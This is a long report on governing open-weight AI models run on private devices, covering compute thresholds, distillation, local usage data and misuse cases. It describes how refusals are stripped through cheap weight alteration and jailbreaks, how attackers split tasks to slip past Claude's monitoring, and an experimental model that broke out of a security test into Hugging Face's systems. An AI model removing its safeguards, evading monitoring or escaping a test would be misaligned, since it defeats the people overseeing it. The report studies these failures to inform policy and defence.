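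Sokhansanj is convincing about rules on use, but he goes too far when he writes that "top-down regulation generally fails when applied to local AI". The companies that train capable models are few and easy to find. A government can make them test a model before publishing it, or block its publication, without inspecting anyone's laptop. It has to act before each model is published, though, and may have no power over a developer abroad. Police can also investigate a fraud without knowing which software wrote the emails.

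He acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about the misuse of local models, partly because it is hard to trace. The problem could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears.

The lack of monitoring also protects legitimate users, so oversight by providers has drawbacks even where it works. Sokhansanj points out that a lawyer who types a client's secrets into a cloud service may risk losing legal protection for them, since the provider can record them. Researchers have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. Local models also let people prepare political material without a company or state reading their drafts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

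### What current law covers

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

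A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

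Providers of open models don't have to supply the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions for this exemption: the licence can't restrict how people use the model, the provider can't make money from it, and the weights, design and usage information must be public. Models with systemic risk don't qualify.

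The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that order is no longer in force. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release.

Two congressional drafts would override state AI laws. The House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft would also give the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That power would matter most for open models, because a government can't keep their weights off private devices after release. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard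 could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

For now, the binding American rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states have enacted such laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation of models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models and also requires them to protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered cloud companies.

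SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold didn't cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than similar American ones. From 2027, a California agency must report every year on whether the threshold needs to change.

### How a distilled model stays below a threshold

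Training computation depends on a model's size and on how much text it learns from. The Commission gives a common approximation for ordinary language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Another company then trains a model with 8 billion weights, also on 15 trillion tokens, and finishes by teaching it to imitate the large model's answers. The smaller model's own training takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the threshold.

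The student benefits from the large model's training, but the Commission's guidelines don't count that computation toward the student's total. They do count the computation used to generate private training examples, including any the developer throws away, but this adds very little. The large model needs about 800 billion FLOP to generate one token, so 10 billion tokens of worked answers would add 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1% of the student's total. The large model would have to generate about 11 trillion tokens to push the student over the threshold.

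The result may differ if one company makes both the large model and the student distilled from it. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model, possibly including distillation, as part of that model's lifecycle, so the company's duties for the large model might also cover the student. An outside company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. DLA Piper observes that much less retraining can change what a model can do.

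Models for personal devices can stay below the threshold even without distillation. The largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion weights. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as any small model in the Commission's examples used, would take 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is under the EU limit and less than a tenth of California's.

Better training methods bring more abilities under the limit each year. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

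Users can also make up for some missing training by letting a model compute for longer. *Position* (Goemans et al., 2026) cites a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by combining many attempts at each problem. No compute threshold counts this extra computation, because it happens after training and on the user's machine.

The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But that standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A student model that matches last year's best model may be able to do everything that worried regulators last year and still not meet the standard.

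### Three places to run a model

Debates about open models and local AI often mix up three situations, which leave very different people in a position to intervene.

| | Open model on rented servers | Company's closed model on its customers' phones | Open model on a private device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the user? | The cloud company knows who pays | The company, if it requires an account | Nobody |
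| Who can read requests? | The cloud company, if it runs the model for the customer | The company, if the phone sends them back | Only the owner |
| Who can change or remove the model? | The customer, though the cloud company can shut down the server | The company, through updates | Only the owner |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming card, so someone who wants to run it might rent a server. Z.ai can't see or stop this use, but the cloud company bills the customer and can close the account. If the cloud company offers the model as a ready-made service, its software also handles every request. Cloud companies sometimes add their own checks. Google, for example, scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform, and keeps requests to some of those models for 60 days. It could do the same with open-weight models. Sokhansanj makes a similar distinction, noting that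 running an open model in a data centre usually takes enough money and equipment to make oversight easier.

When a phone's operating system has a closed model built in, questions can stay on the device, which gives the owner much of the privacy of local AI. The company still decides which model the phone runs, and it can build in a filter, replace the weights in the next update or remove the feature. These powers depend on the phone going online and on the owner not breaking the software's locks. If someone extracted and published the weights, other people could run the model without the company.

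When someone runs an open model on a private device, there is no intermediary between them and the model. Hugging Face may have a record of the download, but it has no further involvement, and the owner can give a friend a copy on a memory stick. The only safeguards that come with the copy are those built into the weights, and the owner can try to remove them. The model still depends on other companies when it has to act outside the device. An agent on a private laptop needs an email account to send messages and a payment service to buy things, and the companies that provide them can check or ban its owner like any other customer.

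## Experiments on safeguards built into downloadable models

When an open model runs on a private device, the developer's only safeguards are those it built into the weights before release. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Developers usually teach refusal late in training, by rewarding the model for declining such requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier study describing the effect of this late training as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. A user who undoes the training can then use those abilities. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the user has to train the model on it.

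### How easily refusals come off

Researchers at Anthropic tested how well refusals hold in GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model from August 2026 that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

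Jeroen Vonk, a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, gives more of Anthropic's figures in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). He reports that the researchers made 50 attempts with each of three techniques. The least successful relied only on wording, and Claude refused it. The other two need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. So the contrast with Claude partly reflects who holds the weights, not only how well each company trained its model.

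Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove the refusals. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests and the altered one refused 2% to 12%, with no drop in its scores on science questions. The computing for the alteration cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

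The model is a capable attacker once its refusals are removed. In 410 attempts to build a complete attack using known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap on the same benchmark, where GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American result was 100%. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

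Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But CAISI had already assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, and described its safeguards and security as "mixed" because they allowed the model to help develop attacks. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. But identity checks don't cover downloaded copies, and Vonk points out that any refusals Z.ai added during those two weeks could be removed.

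Refusals also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall describes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

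### Attempts to make safeguards stick

*Tamper resistance* is a safeguard's ability to survive further training. Researchers often measure it by the number of training steps the safeguard withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change slightly. O'Brien and colleagues write that people can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and that few methods reliably withstand more than a few dozen.

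These safeguards have done poorly in independent tests. TAR, a prominent method from 2024, tries to use a model's safety training to prepare it for tampering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two later studies by other researchers found that TAR held up poorly under further training. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

*Circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing, did better in one of those studies. But the protection quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. An honest user could therefore remove this safeguard by accident while adapting a model to their own documents. Geyko and colleagues' phone experiments show that this kind of adaptation is already possible on a personal device.

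### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a research group), AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether keeping knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse requests. They used specialist biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so they could publish the models and most of the data.

Their filter flags any training document that contains at least two key terms from a list that a language model drew from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents pass this check, so the filter takes little computation. The strong version removes everything it flags, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A weaker version adds a second check in the final phase of training. A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reviews the flagged documents and puts harmless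 ones back. This lowers the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They had to revise the standard test of dangerous biology knowledge, because a model could score 46% on its four-way multiple-choice questions just by picking the longest answer. They removed the questions that other models could guess and added a version that doesn't show the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores outside biology did not appear to drop.

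The filtered models still resisted learning the missing biology after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards could withstand. Training them on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside an open model, but the attack was small. It used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' training data, and took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The experiment shows that filtering can resist an attack by a hobbyist with modest equipment, but it didn't test an attack by a well-funded group with a large collection of specialist text.

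Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both further training and supplied text. This is a serious weakness for private AI because local models can look things up.

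The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. That argument is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when the user needs help understanding forty technical papers and working out how they fit together. Giving that help takes general skill, which filtering doesn't remove.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This training worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them fail.

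### Testing the model an attacker would have

If users can remove a model's refusals, testing it as released can understate its danger. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored zero on one test about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the most dangerous versions of the model it could before releasing it.

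They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it for biology, and trained another for hacking on 264 practice challenges.

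The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

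The hacking version barely improved and stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many tries may be practical on the attacker's own computer but is likely to attract attention on someone else's network.

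OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the modified model didn't reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. This helped OpenAI decide to release the original model.

The method is much more informative than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. But OpenAI judged its own product, and it didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so the tests understate what the rival models could do. The tools were also fairly simple, and better ones could get more out of the same weights years later. AISI says the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

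Wallace and colleagues raise another problem with judging a release by how much it adds to existing models. A series of releases could each add very little but together reach a dangerous level.

### Why biology may be easier to filter than hacking

Specialised facts appear in a limited number of documents, and a model can do most other work without them. Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, guess what might go wrong and test the guess, just as it does when fixing an ordinary bug. Most of GPT-OSS's failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early. Fixing these to improve a model's programming will probably also make it better at hacking.

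Moonshot measured this trade-off in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
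| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced the 57-point gain it would otherwise have made over its predecessor by only about a sixth.

Moonshot's modest stated aim, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), was to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond the limit set by already published models, while keeping the model's general programming skill. It succeeded on its own test, since the released version scores below DeepSeek's model and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. But that limit will rise whenever a less cautious company publishes a better model, and the 81% is the score before anyone tries to train the missing skills back in.

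This experiment differed from *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering began before the models had learned anything. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model may have kept hacking knowledge that K3 had already learned, and filtering from the start might have had a larger effect.

Models can also learn hacking skills through practice. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and credits all the improvement to more practice, through reinforcement learning and artificial training tasks (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). GLM-5.2 solved none of the 100 tasks in one of Anthropic's hacking tests, while GLM-5.3 solved 4%, close to the 6% for Mythos Preview. Filtering a model's training text would not prevent it from learning through practice. Moonshot also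 removed cyber material from its practice tasks, and its model still solved 81%.

Filtering biology data can also fail if it removes too little. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for GPT-OSS. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store facts through repeated exposure. A model that sees a fact 500 times instead of 1,000 will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove the relevant documents altogether.

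### Do small models hold safeguards any better?

The models with the most worrying hacking skills are far too large for ordinary personal devices:

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | High-end phone |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 10 gigabytes | Laptop or gaming card |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | Desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory |
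| GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | 350 gigabytes | Large workstation or server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | Data centre |

OpenAI ran its worst-case tests only on the 120-billion-weight model because it was the more capable of the two. This is a reasonable way to find the upper limit of the danger, but it doesn't show how the laptop-sized version would respond to the same training.

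Refusals don't seem harder to remove from small models than from large ones. Wallace and colleagues list publicly available "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, and Anthropic removed refusals from GLM-5.3, which has about 700 billion. Retraining a small model takes less computing, so removing its safeguards should cost less. But none of these experiments applied the same safeguard to models of several sizes, so they can't show whether size itself matters.

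The evidence for filtering comes mostly from small models. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, and several other projects used models with fewer than 2 billion. In one of these projects, Lee and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. They trained the small model only on filtered data, so a developer could in principle make a safer small model without retraining the large one. Their small models had at most 500 million weights, and the longest attack lasted 500 steps. Wallace and colleagues expect such methods to become more necessary, because even small open models may reach "High" capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

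## Field reports: how local models are used and misused

Nobody knows how many people run downloaded AI models on their own computers, because there is no list of them like the customer records a cloud company keeps. The available figures come from opinion polls, developer surveys, download counts and scans of the internet, none of which measures private use directly.

### How many people run models locally

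The share of the general public that uses local models is probably small. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The most common answers were ChatGPT (31%) and Google Gemini (21%). The list didn't include local models, but only 2% chose "Other". That is only a rough ceiling, because someone who runs a model on a laptop may not think of it as an AI service. A newer poll from October, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), defined AI services as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it doesn't measure local use either.

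Local models are more common among programmers. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 51% of those who answered a question about tools for building agents had used Ollama, a free program for running open models. But only 3,758 people answered, so that is about 1,900 people, or 4% of everyone who took the survey. Others may use Ollama without building agents.

Surveys about open models give much higher figures. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of the 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026 used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But developers can rent an open model from a cloud company, and the survey doesn't show where the models ran. Only 51% of those using open models had put them into finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. They complained mostly about deployment, scaling and maintenance,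 and seldom about model quality.

Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of model downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers publish compressed versions of large companies' models, so there is clearly demand for models that fit on smaller machines. But download counts don't measure how many people use a model, since one person can download it many times and one download can supply a whole office.

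#### Counting machines

Researchers can count some local models by scanning the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of these open machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found only about 10,600 in September 2025, of which 1,500 responded to a test question.

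Much of the difference probably comes from the method. SentinelLABS counted every machine it saw over almost ten months, and 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 machines produced most of the activity.

Neither scan can detect a laptop that keeps Ollama closed to the internet, which is how a private user would normally run it, so the true number of private users could be far higher than either count. The scans also include machines that aren't private devices, since about a third were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a separate study, points out that Ollama can also pass requests on to models in the cloud.

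The scans are more informative about what people run. Of the model formats SentinelLABS saw, 72% used 4-bit weights, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. Such models fit on a good laptop or an ordinary gaming graphics card.

### Why people choose them

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and closely analysed a sample of the discussions.

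Privacy was a common motive. One member used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on the machine. Others wanted reliability. A company can change a cloud model without warning, and one member said such updates had broken their work. A local model stays the same until its owner replaces it, and it works offline.

Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest cloud service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself. Both can be right, since local AI is cheap for someone who already owns the hardware and has a lot of work for it.

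Some members wanted models that refuse less, for writing horror stories or for erotic role-play. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines on which the model had standing instructions to ignore its safety training, but the owners may have had similar reasons, so the instructions don't show that they intend a crime. The forum's members are enthusiasts, so their reasons may not be typical. Still, Mozilla, which commissioned the SlashData survey, reports that cost and privacy were also developers' main reasons for choosing a model.

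Whether researchers may use AI can depend on privacy. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested local models on preparing data from population studies, which follow the same people for years and hold sensitive records. The models reproduced much of the work of human-written scripts, although a person should still check the code. The best models needed high-end consumer hardware, but no participant's data had to leave the institution.

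### Models on company laptops

An employee can get the same privacy from an employer. Companies usually control AI use by watching their networks, where they can block a chatbot's website or spot a confidential file leaving. Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla, an engineer, argues in a VentureBeat guest article that this fails when staff run models on their laptops, because no data crosses the network. An engineer can download a model, turn off the Wi-Fi and give it the company's code without leaving a network record.

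Kandakatla worries less about leaks than about the risks of using unvetted models. Such a model may write insecure code, and its licence may forbid commercial use. Some older model files can also run malicious programs when someone opens them. He offers no data on how often these problems occur. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, likewise warns that many organisations adopt open models without addressing the risks.

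Employers can still look for local models on the laptops they own. Kandakatla suggests checking for very large model files, programs such as Ollama and heavy use of the graphics chip. An employer can install software that does this on every work machine. Nobody has the same access to employees' own computers, so a worker who takes the files home can't be monitored this way.

### Misuse in which someone identified the model

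The clearest evidence of harm from local models concerns sexual images. DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, was a variant of a small image model that ordinary computers could run. Puri, the RAND researcher who measured how fast models shrink, reports that people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies appeared elsewhere after the original was taken down, and he says they still contribute to sexual extortion.

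The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a single month (*How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, 2023). Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download all the software they needed and then make images offline, where nobody could detect them. It found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, but the count doesn't show which models made them.

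Police have found some suspects because they allegedly shared or sold AI-generated abuse images. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of these images with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Instagram had reported his account after he allegedly sent images to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation that began with a Danish man who had been selling access to AI-generated abuse material online. Someone who made such images and never shared them would have been much harder to find.

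The evidence on fraud is thinner. In 2023 the email security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, few enough to fit on a phone. SlashNext asked WormGPT for a fraudulent business email and found the result persuasive. But customers used the chatbot through the seller's service, so they still relied on an intermediary, although one with no interest in stopping them.

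Two cases from 2025 show how easily reports of AI malware can mislead. In August the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B through Ollama. Researchers at New York University had made it as an experiment, and no criminal is known to have used it. A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency team had described real malware that used a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen, and had linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. But the model ran on Hugging Face's servers, so a host could have blocked the requests.

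There is therefore good evidence that people use downloaded models to make illegal images. Public cases show that open models can help with fraud and malware, but few are confirmed crimes committed with a model on the offender's own machine. SentinelLABS also raises the possibility that criminals could use other people's exposed machines. The owners would pay for the electricity, and the requests would seem to come from ordinary homes.

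### What a provider can catch

Misuse of cloud models leaves a much fuller record than misuse of local ones. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

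The attackers told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. A filter that checked one request at a time could easily have missed the operation. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent.

| Step | What Anthropic needed | If the attackers had run a model privately |
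|---|---|---|
| Notice the activity | Requests or patterns of account use | No provider could have noticed |
| Work out its extent | Stored records from several accounts | Records would exist only on the attackers' machines |
| Close the accounts | Control over access | There would be no accounts to close |
| Warn the targets | Records showing whom the group had attacked | Targets would have to notice the attack themselves |
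| Inform the authorities | Evidence from the investigation | Victims could still report what they found |
| Improve detection | Examples of the group's requests | Only traces left on victims' networks would be available |

The attackers' agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, which a company can see from their timing without reading the content. But a company can't use timing to tell an attack from a busy programmer's agents. Anthropic needed the content to find out what the group was doing and to whom.

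The case also shows the limits of monitoring, since some break-ins succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign. Anthropic gave outside researchers few technical details to check, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works. The targets also had their own defences. An attack has to cross the victim's network wherever the model runs, so the victim's security team can still detect it.

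A group with a state's resources used Claude even though it could have run an open model without being monitored. Perhaps it thought Claude was enough better to justify the risk of detection, or perhaps it didn't expect Anthropic to notice. If the first explanation is right, such groups will be less likely to expose themselves this way as open models improve.

### Puri's simulated campaigns

Real cases rarely identify the model, so Puri asked how much computing power known kinds of harm would require. He took past campaigns, most of which didn't use modern AI, and worked out what AI models would have to produce to repeat them.

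| Campaign | What the models would have to produce |
|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015, which cost it over $46 million | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts in two weeks |
| Sexual extortion with DeepNude-style images | About 100,000 images over one to three months |
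| Telephone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

He divided each campaign into text, image and audio tasks and measured the load such tasks put on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. The voice fraud, for example, needs one model to turn the victim's speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to speak it.

Many details of the campaigns are uncertain, so Puri ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. For the Twitter campaign, he varied the number of posts from 50,000 to 100,000, their length from 50 to 100 tokens and the model's size from 2 billion to 30 billion weights. He then widened the resulting ranges tenfold at each end to allow for extra steps, such as researching a victim, and for more efficient software.

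A single V100 or an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could handle most of the estimated ranges. Ten V100s exceeded the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

The laptop from the chatbot example writes 25 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model. At 75 tokens each, the 65,000 Twitter posts from the two-week campaign come to about 4.9 million tokens, which the laptop would take a little over two days to write.

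#### Would a lower compute limit help?

Governments could respond by restricting much smaller amounts of computing power. To see whom this would affect, Puri estimated the computation needed for five legitimate jobs:

| Job | Trillion FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
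| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for fraud for a day | 100–1,000 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |

Puri's own figures don't support his conclusion that every one of these jobs needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. The smallest version of the Twitter campaign takes 10,000 trillion FLOP (50,000 posts × 50 tokens × 2 billion weights × 2 FLOP per weight for each token), and the largest takes 600,000 trillion. Even the smallest is well above his estimates for the email filter and the call centre.

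His figure for the email filter also seems to contain a mistake. He assumes 1,000 employees, 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email, which makes 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 he gives. Correcting this raises the filter's total to about 10,000 trillion FLOP, the same as the smallest Twitter campaign.

The practical conclusion still holds despite these problems. Harmful and legitimate uses overlap, so a limit low enough to stop the Twitter campaign would also stop most protein research. It would mainly affect legitimate users, because companies and scientists far outnumber organised fraudsters.

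#### What the simulations assume

Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for these crimes, though he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this. He cites an experiment in which a 7-billion-weight model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. His evidence on fraudulent emails comes from Claude 3.5, a much larger closed model, although he notes that several small open models have since overtaken it in users' ratings. His assumption seems safer for short posts and images than for a long conversation with someone suspicious.

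Criminals also need more than computing power. The Twitter campaign used 13,000 accounts, which a company can find and close. In the email simulation, Puri assumes that the attackers already control the corporate accounts they write from. He shows convincingly that a lack of computing power would not prevent these campaigns, but he doesn't show that someone with a laptop could carry them out.

### Why the record is lopsided

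Providers find misuse because they have logs and staff who search them, and they have reasons to publish some of what they find. Nobody is in that position with private models, and the victim of a fraud usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email, let alone on whose computer.

Uneven detection can distort the public record. Suppose, as a made-up example, that criminals misuse cloud models 100 times and local models 1,000 times. Providers catch half of the cloud cases, and investigators trace 1% of the local cases to a local model. The record would then contain 50 cloud cases and 10 local ones, although local misuse was ten times as common.

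Local misuse may also simply be rare, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't prove there is a large hidden problem. Criminals have ordinary reasons to prefer the cloud, including better models and no need to buy hardware. Provider reports can also exaggerate the harm, because they include failed attempts and companies choose which cases to publish.

The bias differs between crimes. Abuse images can turn up on forums and social networks, where the IWF and the police find them whether they came from a laptop or a data centre. That may be why local models appear much more clearly in image cases than in fraud. An email carries no comparable sign of its origin. Puri cites a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly, but the figure doesn't show how many of the emails AI wrote.

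Surveys of victims don't depend on provider logs. In a McAfee survey that Puri cites, a quarter of US adults said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Such surveys can track harm over time, but people may not recognise a cloned voice and can't know which model produced it.

Investigators can answer that question by examining seized computers. A private user's model, instructions and results may all still be on the disk, as prosecutors say they were in the Wisconsin case, so local use can leave good evidence to find once there is a suspect. But police seize computers from people they already have another reason to investigate, who may be more careless than other users.

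## Proposals for governing private models, and the case for leaving them private

Outsiders can't monitor a private model while it runs, so most proposals for governing one place controls elsewhere: before the developer publishes the weights, on the sites that distribute them, inside the user's chip, or where the harm would happen.

### Before release

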